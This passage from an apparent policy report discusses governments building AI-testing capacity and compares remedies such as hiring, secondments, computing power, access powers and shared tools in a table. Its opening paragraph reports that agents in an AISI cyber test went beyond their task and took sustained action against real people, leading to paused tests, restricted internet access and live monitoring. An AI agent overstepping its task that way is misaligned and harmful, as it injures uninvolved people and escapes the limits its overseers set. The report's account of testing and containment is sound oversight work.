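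Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber security test and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work at the end of September. AISI has more money and better access than almost any other public tester, so an agency starting now should expect to spend a good part of its budget on containing the models it tests.

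These limits weaken the claim that technical capacity will let governments replace blunt rules with precise ones. If nobody can yet measure a danger well, a skilled regulator may still want a crude limit. Bank supervisors, for example, kept simple capital floors alongside banks' own models. Skilled testers can still tell ministers how far to trust a result. AISI found the decline in monitorability because it already had the staff and early access to look for it.

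### The remedies compared

The last column of the table lists the crude measure that each remedy could most plausibly replace, based on the cases of Italy, Virginia and Fable 5 where they apply. Each entry is for a government that has at least some of the other remedies, because each remedy depends on the others.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Independence from developers | Blunt instrument it might replace |
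|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | About $87,000–$195,000 a year in pay for each expert | Five to nine months per recruit in the United States if clearance follows hiring | High, though some staff hope for jobs in industry | Outsourced oversight, because officials can repeat a company's tests |
| Secondments | A salary, sometimes shared with the home employer | Months, depending on clearance | Low for company staff, higher for academics | A hasty ban such as the Fable 5 order, if the experts are in place before the incident |
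| Computing power | About $1.7 million in test runs per model; far more for a supercomputer | Days to buy queries, years to build a machine | High if the government pays, low if the developer does | Blanket limits on open models, which officials could test themselves |
| Access powers | Little to legislate, more to use and to keep the material secure | Two years from the AI Act's entry into force to the AI Office's powers, then three weeks to its first requests | High, because the company cannot withdraw its cooperation | Bans used as leverage to get information, as in Italy |
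| Shared tools | €9 million for the EU's six contracts | 20 months for DualChem | Depends on the contractor's owners and other clients | Bans on a whole technology, as NIST's face recognition test allowed in Virginia |
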